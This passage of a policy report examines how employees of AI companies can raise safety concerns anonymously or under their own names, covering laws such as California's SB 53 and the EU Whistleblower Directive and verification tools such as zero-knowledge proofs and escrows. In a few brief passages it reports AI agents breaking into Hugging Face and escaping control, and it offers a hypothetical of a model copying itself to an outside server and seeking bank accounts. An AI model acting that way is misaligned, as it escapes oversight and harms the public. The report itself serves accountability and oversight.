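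The employee with evidence about the medicines chatbot would be one of five suspects, and an investigator would soon notice if only one of the five had argued against the launch. She could reduce the risk of being identified by describing the dosing error and telling a regulator which test log to request, without quoting the message. The company might still suspect her once the regulator asked for that log. But a request for a whole set of test records would point to her less clearly than a quotation would, and the regulator would find the message for itself.

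### What a signature buys

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons under his own name. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

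An unsigned post with the same words would probably have been ignored, because anyone can claim to have worked at Anthropic. Coxon's name let readers confirm that he had, and his resignation showed that he was willing to give up his job over his opinion. But his name can't fully explain the senators' response. Other well-known researchers had issued public warnings when they left AI companies, and no legislation had advanced as a result. Coxon spoke two months after the Hugging Face breach had put the subject on front pages, so the senators may have been ready to act anyway.

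A named insider can also testify. William Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter as a former OpenAI employee, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Senators can ask a witness what he saw and how he knows it, which they can't do with a signatory listed only as "Anonymous, formerly OpenAI".

Signing also lets people answer a company's accusations. When OpenAI accused its former researchers of mishandling information, they could reply in detail, case by case. An anonymous source who corrects the company's version of events risks revealing how much he knows. But a signed reply can also publicize an accusation. OpenAI had not publicly mentioned an executive's email, so Wang had to disclose the accusation against herself to rebut it.

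Outcomes for named insiders vary widely. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, followed six people who eventually put their names to their disclosures. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. One still works for the company where they raised concerns, and another won their legal case but can't find work. Like the cases of Beri and Baker's notable whistleblowers, these six can't show what usually happens.

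AIWI also found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns through journalists without giving their names publicly. It judged that these concerns were, if anything, more specific about the companies' operations than those of the six. This fits the insider's dilemma, since people with specific facts have the most to fear. AIWI calls the disclosures anonymous, but many were probably confidential, because journalists usually want to know who their source is before they publish. A reporter who knows the source can vouch for them, though not testify in their place.

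Employees find it much easier to sign a public statement when their bosses sign it too. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously.

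The companies' reactions explain much of the difference. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the statement and that its organisers had verified the signatories' identities. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing view the same day, but Meta's chief scientist had signed. The statement was also addressed to the government and accused no employer of wrongdoing. Because signing carried so little risk, the identity checks deterred few people, and they made the total believable. The hundreds of names show that many insiders worry about the pace of AI, but not that the same people would sign a complaint about their own manager or that AI staff no longer need anonymity.

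### Do employees trust the internal channels?

Many insiders would presumably rather report a problem internally than go to a journalist or resign. Whether they do depends on knowing how and expecting it to be safe. *Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports from interviews that many current and former employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than open retaliation such as dismissal.

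The second remark points to a weakness in promises not to fire people. An employee who gets duller projects after reporting a problem would struggle to prove why, and an anonymous channel may protect her better than a rule would. But the interview findings don't include percentages. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protection, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it.

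AIWI has launched a survey with Coventry University, asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what would stop them from speaking up and which channels they could use. There seem to be no published results yet, so nobody can say what share of AI staff trust their employer's hotline.

The survey faces this report's central problem, because its designers want to verify that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. They recruit through selected entry points, ask small questions that only an insider could answer, and look for contradictory responses. They also promise to collect no metadata, yet say on the same page that they monitor "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. The two statements may be compatible if the second covers only how people move through the form. But a nervous engineer could easily read them as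 a contradiction and close the page, and the survey would then miss the people whose distrust it is meant to measure.

Company policies have improved on paper. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for lacking specific guarantees and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most of OpenAI's staff could be dismissed at will and might lose large future payouts. OpenAI has since published a 13-page version. According to AIWI, it puts the compliance team in charge of reports and partly or fully addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was revising the policy before it received the group's assessment, so the campaign may deserve only part of the credit.

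Anthropic has also published a policy, which covers breaches of its own safety commitments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's new version. AIWI asked one company, which it didn't name, for its policy and received a cease-and-desist letter in response, according to The Information. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of companies' own answers, four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. That is the right standard for AI, because an engineer may see a worrying test result long before anyone can prove harm.

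OpenAI's new policy was in place months before the October dismissals. An employee deciding whether to use the 13-page policy will probably give more weight to what she thinks happened to three colleagues than to the policy's terms.

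## Laws on anonymous reporting by AI company staff

A company can rewrite its own whistleblowing policy and usually decides whether an employee has followed it, but it has neither power over a law. Lawmakers can help insiders mainly by requiring companies or agencies to accept anonymous reports and by banning punishment of the people who make them.

Anonymity and a ban on retaliation are each weak alone. The contents of an unsigned report may reveal who wrote it, and without a ban the company can then dismiss the author. A ban usually helps only after she has lost her job, and the employer will normally give another reason for the dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual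 discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the same is true of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers that October.

In the first section's model, a duty to accept unsigned reports lowers p, the chance of exposure, and a ban on retaliation lowers r, the chance of retaliation. The employee with the manager's message puts the benefit of reporting at 30 points, the effort at 5 and the loss of her job at 100. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of identifying her from an unsigned report, since only five people saw the message, and a ban cuts the chance of retaliation from 60% to 30%. With only an anonymous channel, her burden is 5 + (0.5 × 0.6 × 100) = 35 points. It is also 35 if she signs her report with only a ban in place. Since 35 exceeds the benefit of 30, she reports only if she has both protections, which lower her burden to 20.

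Reporting anonymously can also make a retaliation case harder to win. An employee generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she was the reporter. If she reported anonymously, the employer can say it had no idea who made the report.

| Law | Must someone accept unsigned reports? | Ban on retaliation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, the largest developers | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
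| EU Whistleblower Directive | Each member state decides | Yes, including for anonymous reporters who are later identified | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US securities whistleblower programme | The regulator accepts them, but pays awards only to people who used a lawyer | Yes | In force since 2011 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | No | Yes | Not passed |

### Who must run an anonymous channel in California

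SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only large frontier developers have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

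*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large one. That count was probably too low even then, since Anthropic had published a compliance framework for SB 53 the month before. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff published three days after LawAI's count, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers subject to Californian and EU safety rules.

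By late 2026, all four companies almost certainly have to run an anonymous reporting channel. They have kept training bigger models, and their revenue is well above the threshold. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so SpaceX's revenue counts too, as an affiliate's.) Meta probably has to run one as well. There seems to be no official list of the companies covered, and companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate which ones have crossed the computing threshold.

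The law guarantees access to the channel only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As LawAI notes, this could mean much of the staff, since anyone in information security helps prevent model theft. It could also mean only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

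Covered employees can use the channel to report two things. One is a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to do one of three things:

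- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This law gives the employee with the manager's message almost no protection. A chatbot that doubles children's doses might kill more than 50 children over a year, but not in one incident, and confusing pounds with kilograms isn't on the law's list. Her company is also unlikely to be a frontier developer. California's older whistleblower law would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law, but she may not know whether it did. New York's law would protect her better because, according to LawAI, it covers people who report a significant danger to even one person.

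The definition is also a problem for frontier staff. Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents did escape control, but someone reporting the danger beforehand would have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Reporting that OpenAI was breaking its published framework, if it was, might have been safer.

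### Updating someone the company cannot identify

Under SB 53, a large developer must give anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. The statute doesn't specify how to update someone who reported anonymously.

The obvious way to send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter is through the online mailbox that company hotlines already use. The updates would also give the company a regular chance to follow up with the reporter. But most anonymous hotline reporters never log back in, so many updates will presumably go unread. If a reporter loses her password, the company can't send her a new one.

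Checking the mailbox also carries some risk, because each login from a work laptop could leave a trace, and an employee who follows a case for a year may log in twelve times. An outside host would help, as long as its contract forbids it to give the company connection records. The company also has to be careful what it writes, because an update that mentions an interview with a named colleague reveals something about the investigation to a reader the company can't identify. Its lawyers may therefore reduce the updates to "the matter remains under review".

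At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives insiders an anonymous route to the board, which is part of what the *Right to Warn* signatories asked for in 2024. It also makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. But the exclusion doesn't extend to accused managers below that level, and the statute doesn't specify who should run the channel. LawAI worries that the company's lawyers could run it, or an executive who might be the subject of a report.

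Restricting who can use a reporting channel can also weaken anonymity. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, particularly if only covered employees can use the channel. Opening it to all staff would make reporters harder to identify, because more people could have written each report. SB 53 allows companies to do this but doesn't require it, and it doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify who wrote a report.

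### When good faith is not enough

SB 53 sets a stricter standard for protection from retaliation than for using its reporting channel. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that the information shows a danger or a breach, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that someone can therefore use the channel exactly as the law intends and still have no claim under the ban if the company identifies and punishes her.

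Suppose an engineer on a large developer's safety team reads a test log in which a model seems to have copied itself to an outside server and started looking for bank accounts. Alarmed, he sends an anonymous report in good faith within the hour. The server was a simulation, as he could have learned from a file in the same folder. Only four people had opened the log that day, so the company works out who wrote the report and fires him.

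He was entitled to use the channel because he acted in good faith. But in court the company will argue that a reasonable engineer would have opened the file first, and if the judge agrees, SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't protect him. California's general whistleblower law won't protect him either, because it also requires reasonable cause.

| The engineer's belief | May he use the channel? | Does the ban protect him if identified? |
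|---|---|---|
| Honest, and a careful colleague would have shared it | Yes | Yes, even if he was wrong |
| Honest, but a quick check would have corrected it | Yes | Probably not |
| He knows the report is false | No | No |

He doesn't lose his protection just because he was mistaken. If the file had been missing or ambiguous, he would probably have had reasonable cause. But he has to judge this in advance, while looking at a frightening log, and conscientious people are the most likely to worry about getting it wrong.

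The stricter test makes some sense when someone goes to a government agency, since a careless accusation could start an official investigation. It is harder to justify for internal reports, because a careless one may waste a few hours of an investigator's time but doesn't have to damage anyone's reputation. California could close the gap by protecting everyone who uses the internal channel in good faith. Some AI companies say they already do this, but a company's promise may be harder to enforce than a statute.

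SB 53's wording has another gap for people who reported nothing. The general law also bars an employer from punishing someone because the employer "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information", but SB 53's ban mentions only punishment "for disclosing". If the company had fired one of the other three people who opened the log, that person might have had no claim under SB 53, though a court could read the ban more broadly.

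### Contractors, small fines and the state's hotline

SB 53 protects only employees. A contracted red-teamer, whose main worry is her next contract, is not protected unless she can persuade a court that she is really an employee, which might work for someone on a long full-time contract with one company. The law also leaves out independent organisations that evaluate models. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protections for these organisations at the last minute, so an AI company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop its evaluators from warning a regulator. Winshell (2025) also blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

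LawAI's other main criticism concerns the size of the fines. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask the court to let her keep her job during the case, and the judge must consider whether refusing would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the company may have to pay her lawyers' fees.

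Commentators disagree about what else she could recover. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the statute doesn't specify back pay or damages, and expects long arguments over them. LawAI thinks she would be entitled to damages. The statute preserves remedies under other laws, which favours LawAI's reading, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would want a clearer answer.

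Employees can also go directly to the state Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The section of the Labor Code that sets up the hotline requires the Attorney General to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but doesn't require this at later stages. LawAI therefore goes slightly too far when it objects that the law requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality for these outside channels. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but lets the Attorney General pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law doesn't list the reporter's own safety.

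The state's Office of Emergency Services must separately provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, and the law doesn't require the form to include a name. The office must review incidents that companies report, but it can choose whether to review those reported by the public.

### Europe protects anonymous reporters who are later identified

Article 6 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive lets member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Spain requires internal channels to allow them. Under German law, internal reporting offices should deal with any anonymous reports they receive, but they don't have to set up their channels to allow them.

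Under Article 6, someone who reports anonymously but is later identified and suffers retaliation has the same protection as someone who signed the report. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. So the engineer who didn't open the file might lose in Europe too, but he can be certain that reporting anonymously won't count against him.

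The Directive also protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, former staff, volunteers and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish in place of the person who reported. LawAI thinks SB 53's lack of protection for relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The Directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when an official report has led to no action, while SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

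The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, then return to a secure inbox to read updates and answer the office's questions. This is the same kind of two-way contact that SB 53 implies, except that it is with a regulator.

For its first eight months, the tool offered anonymity without a matching ban on retaliation. According to Kodama and Chen, the Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act starts in August 2026 and applies to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but the Directive usually won't protect her if her employer finds out.

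An American employee may find some protection in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has not. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through their work for the company, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it. This appears to cover contractors, and Kodama and Chen don't mention any limit to European staff. But the companies made this promise to the EU, so an American employee might struggle to enforce it herself.

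### The SEC learns the name last

The SEC, the US regulator that received the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements, can pay a tipster 10 to 30% of the money collected if the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Anyone can send a tip anonymously, but those who do must act through a lawyer if they want an award.

An employee who reports anonymously to the SEC through a lawyer first fills in the SEC's form and signs it under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps the signed form and sends the information to the SEC without her name. The SEC can send its questions to the lawyer. Before the SEC pays an award, she must reveal her identity to the agency, which generally has to keep it from everyone else, including her employer.

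NASA learns the reporter's name at the start of the process, while the SEC learns it at the end. NASA gives her a receipt that can get a penalty waived, and the SEC offers money, often years later. Both arrangements leave her with dated proof of her report, which would help an anonymous tipster who later had to prove in court that she had contacted the SEC before her employer fired her.

The lawyer partly makes up for the missing name by confirming that the tipster exists, giving the SEC someone to call, and holding a document that could put her in legal trouble if she lied. He is also likely to turn away weak cases, because whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of the award. This screening works less well for tips with no prospect of an award, which include most AI safety concerns. An employee could use the programme if her company had misled investors about its safety work, but not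 merely because its model was dangerous.

Securities law also addresses agreements that frighten people into silence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the SEC, even if nobody can show that a particular employee stayed quiet as a result. SB 53 similarly prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting.

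### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) on 15 May 2025. The bill would ban retaliation but wouldn't require anyone to accept an anonymous report.

The ban is broader than California's. It isn't limited to frontier developers, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They can report to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager, and need only a reasonable belief that they are right.

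This would suit the employee with the manager's message. A dosing error is a danger to public health, and the message is evidence that the company knew and launched anyway. A colleague who knew about the error but hadn't seen the message would be in a weaker position. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could cite almost any response, however feeble, to argue that the report wasn't protected.

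Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could win her job back, double her lost pay, damages and legal costs. No employment contract could force her into private arbitration. She couldn't stay anonymous once she filed the complaint, because the department has to notify the employer of it.

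Double back pay could roughly equal an engineer's normal total pay if a court counted only cash and not equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. Doubling a year's cash pay would give about $480,000 to $620,000. Gitau and colleagues say the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and want the bill to mention it explicitly. They also propose protecting visas, covering staff at outside evaluation organisations, and presuming retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report.

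The bill has not become law. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as waiting in a Senate committee. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had tried to pass the measure faster by offering nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already included them.

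In mid-October the defence bill existed in two versions, one passed by the full House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). There is no sign that the whistleblower text had become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

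Another federal bill, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that draft might cancel SB 53's requirement to run an anonymous channel. If it did, and Congress also passed Grassley's ban, AI staff across the country would be better protected against punishment, but those in California would lose their legal right to report anonymously.

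### How many people use these channels

There seem to be no published figures on reports through SB 53's internal channels or the AI Office's tool. From 1 January 2027, the California Attorney General must publish yearly totals of employees' reports, with identifying details removed. These totals will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so they won't show how often staff use the anonymous channels inside their companies. The Attorney General may also have to keep the totals vague because so few companies are subject to the law. If they showed that one employee had complained about one model, the company might guess who it was.

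The SEC reported receiving about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many insiders trust the programme, but it shows that a channel with no limit on submissions can fill up even without AI.

Distrust of government may be a bigger obstacle to reporting by AI staff than the details of the law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, so the survey may have reached only a few people who were already unhappy. They also report that California's Attorney General was hiring an AI expert, which might encourage more reports than another promise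 of anonymity would.

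## Ways to check a reporter without publishing a name

A ban on retaliation helps an employee only after her company has found out who she is. She would be safer if it never found out, but whoever receives her report still needs some of what a name provides: a reason to believe her, a way to ask her questions, and a limit on how many reports one person can send. Other methods can provide each of these, but no single method provides all three.

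### An intermediary who knows the source

The oldest way is to have someone else check the reporter's credentials. The employee who found the manager's message about the medicines chatbot could show the message and her staff badge to a lawyer, a journalist or a support organisation. That intermediary could then tell a regulator that the source works at the company and could have seen what she describes. Anonymous tipsters who want an SEC award already have to use a lawyer in much the same way.

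Psst, a non-profit that offers legal help to technology and government workers, can vet AI staff without publishing their names. According to AIWI, an employee's first consultation with Psst's lawyers can be anonymous. Legal privilege covers the conversation, so a court generally can't make the lawyer repeat it. If the employee decides to go to the press, Psst looks for a journalist who specialises in the subject. One of its staff told Columbia Journalism Review that they wait until they have more than "just another tip in the wild".

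The regulator has to trust the intermediary's judgement, and the employee has to trust it to keep her identity secret. The intermediary now holds both her name and her report, and a thief or a careless colleague could find them together. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, also warns that a court might order a journalist to reveal a source. A badge proves only that the employee works there, so the intermediary still has to judge whether the message is genuine. Checking each source can take hours of skilled work, which is reasonable for a few employees but not for the stream of reports that reached curl.

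An intermediary can also reveal a name when there is a good reason, such as proof that the employee forged her evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly suggests that an intermediary could hold the identities of the people behind AI agents and disclose them only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal action.

### A mailbox that both sides can open

GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop are free programs that let the recipient of a report question the sender without knowing the sender's name. News organisations use both, and companies, public agencies and anti-corruption groups also use GlobaLeaks. A SecureDrop source connects through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. She uploads her report and receives a random code name of several words, which she can enter later to read and answer the journalist's questions. GlobaLeaks gives sources a numbered receipt for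 the same purpose.

The code shows that the person answering sent the report, or at least has the sender's code. It doesn't show where the sender works. The sender has to trust her own computer and trust the people who run the server to set it up properly. Psst tells people who open its site on a work device or network to leave, because their employer may already have logged the visit.

As with company hotlines, this helps only if the source comes back to check. Hush Line, the tip-line software on which Psst based its safe, has a simpler feature that gives the sender a private link for checking the status of her message. This may reassure her that someone has read it, but an investigator who needs to know which test log to open has to be able to ask her.

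### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptography can give anonymous reports some of the credibility they lack when they simply arrive in a mailbox. The main tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which *Redactable Signature Schemes and Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2023) defines as a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a woman wants to convince her colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him have different colours. He holds them behind his back, shows her one, hides it again, and then shows her either the same ball or the other one. She tells him whether he switched. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

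Computers can do something similar with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a company signed a digital staff card for each employee, a reporter could prove that she holds a card with a valid signature without showing the name on it. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) describes credentials of this kind. Holders can also prove that the issuer hasn't cancelled their card, as an employer would need to do when someone leaves. Some of the most compact proofs require users to trust the people who ran an initial set-up.

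A company has little reason to issue anonymous cards to its critics, so most working tools use signatures and records that already exist for other purposes.

### Proof of employment without a name

StealthNote is a website where people can post anonymously as members of an organisation. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, explains how it turns an ordinary "Sign in with Google" button into proof of employment:

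1. The employee writes a message, and the app computes a hash of it, which would change if anyone altered the text.
2. She signs in with her work account. Google returns a signed token containing her name, her email address, her company's domain and the hash.
3. Her browser produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a token with Google's signature, this domain and this hash. The token itself stays on her device.
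4. The website checks the proof and publishes the message under the company's domain.

Readers can check the proof themselves, so they don't have to trust the website about where the author works. But they do have to trust Google and whoever manages the company's accounts. In the design Lisa A. describes, the hash appears both in the token Google signed and in the public proof, so Google might be able to work out which account it belonged to. This would be a particular worry for someone at Google DeepMind, because Google is also her employer. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a survey on an online forum, points out that the website's host can also remove posts.

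StealthNote works only for organisations that use Google accounts. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on prototypes that use other evidence, which Trapp describes:

- **The office network.** The employee connects to Psst from work, and the tool disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Psst's server recognises the company's network address and gives her a signed token. Guests on the network could get one too, and smaller companies often have no recognisable block of addresses.
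- **A LinkedIn account.** If LinkedIn has already verified her work email, a browser extension can prove this while hiding her name and full address. Former employees can use it if they verified the address before they left.
- **A shopping list.** The tool generates a random grocery list, which she emails from her work account to her personal one. The company's mail server signs outgoing messages automatically, so she can upload the email as proof that she has a company address.

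Trapp reports that, in Psst's experience, outsiders rarely pose as insiders at large organisations, and that lawyers or journalists would later catch any who did. The greater danger is probably to real employees, because a company that learned what the grocery lists look like could search its outgoing mail for them. The server that checks the uploaded email may also see the sender's address, in which case the sender has to trust the people who run the server.

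These tools prove that the report's author is one of perhaps thousands of people at the company, but not that the author saw the manager's message. Such proof makes the report more believable than a post from a stranger, but most of the investigation is still to do.

### One person, one account

Outside researchers don't need to prove where they work, but a platform may want to stop them from opening a new account after every ban. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. A government could offer one to everyone with a tax number, for example, and other organisations could issue their own.

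The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential from it. When she joins a reporting platform, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential and hasn't used it there before. She has a pseudonym that works only on that platform. Even if the issuer and several platforms combined their records, they couldn't connect her accounts or find her name. The platform still has to trust the issuer not to give anyone more than one credential.

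A bug bounty platform could enforce a ban without collecting passports if it required an anonymous credential that an issuer gives each person only once. This would work less well if people could get credentials from many issuers, because someone with three could open three accounts. People could also sell or lend their credentials, so Adler and colleagues want holders to renew them or prove their identity again from time to time.

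Separate pseudonyms would also prevent an honest researcher with an excellent record on one platform from using the credential to prove it on another. Nor could a project warn others about a persistent spammer, as Stenberg hopes projects will. The credential also doesn't show whether its holder wrote a report or copied it from a chatbot, though a platform could limit how many reports each person sends.

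Simpler anonymous credentials are already common. According to *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on the Cryptography Engineering blog, the most widely deployed standard is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare helped write so people could skip the puzzles websites use to block bots. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as closely related to their proposal. No AI reporting system seems to use personhood credentials yet.

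### Waiting for a second witness

An employee may be willing to sign a complaint if she knows she won't be the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that she deposit it with an intermediary, who keeps it sealed until someone else complains about the same person. Since depositors don't know whether anyone else has complained, investigators have less reason to suspect the second complainant of copying the first.

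An escrow could also help people who aren't sure that what they saw was wrong. An engineer might dismiss a worrying test result as a misunderstanding until she learns that a colleague was worried too.

But escrow can also hide complaints that people would have made openly. Ayres and Unkovic simulated sexual harassment at a university, using guesses gathered informally from professors and students. With an escrow, the chance that a harasser would face an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. For professors with four victims, it rose from 34.4% to 40.7%. For those with only one, it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because some victims who would have complained openly instead made a deposit that nobody could match. On average, a deposit had a 74% chance of staying sealed. The figures depend on the guesses, but an escrow always does worse when there is only one possible complainant.

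Callisto, an American non-profit, runs such a system for survivors of sexual assault. According to Callisto, a survivor enters the state where the assault happened, her contact details, and an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. When another survivor enters the same identifier, a lawyer can decrypt the entries and contact each survivor. A match doesn't trigger a report to the police or the university, and the survivors decide what to do.

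*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites early results from an older version of Callisto at 13 universities. Students who visited the Callisto website after an assault were five times more likely to report the assault than those who didn't visit it. This doesn't show that Callisto caused the difference, since people who look for a reporting website are probably already thinking about reporting. Culture of Respect's directory entry for the current version, *Callisto Vault*, rates the evidence for that version as "Emerging".

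Whoever runs an escrow holds a list of accusations that powerful people would like to see. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) argues that such systems can always leak while humans have access to the data. An accused manager could also file a false complaint against himself to find out whether anyone else had complained. Arun and colleagues address both problems by dividing each deposited complaint among several independent organisations, a majority of which must cooperate to open it. Each complaint is tied to a verified identity, which the authorities learn if there is a match, so the manager would expose himself if his false complaint matched a real one.

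In their design, each person also chooses how many matching complaints there must be before hers opens. If three people choose 2, 3 and 5, all the complaints stay sealed. If a fourth person then chooses 3, three people are willing to be in a group of three, so their complaints open and the complaint from the person who chose 5 stays sealed.

Psst's safe offers escrow to technology workers, including those at AI companies. They can ask for a lawyer immediately, wait for a matching report, or just store a dated record. Psst's lawyers currently look for matches by comparing tags for the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Harvard's prototype would do this automatically. It would split each encrypted report among several servers, which would release the pieces only after a match.

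### Will a second witness file?

Suppose n people saw the same thing, and each independently files a report with probability p. The chance that nobody files is (1−p)^n, and the chance that exactly one person does is np(1−p)^(n−1). The chance of at least two reports is what remains:

1 − (1−p)^n − np(1−p)^(n−1)

Five people saw the manager's message. If each has a 20% chance of filing, the chance of a match is 1 − 0.328 − 0.410, or about 26%. The table compares this with the chance that at least one person files, which is enough for an ordinary anonymous channel.

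| Witnesses | Chance that each files | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 10% | 99% | 97% |

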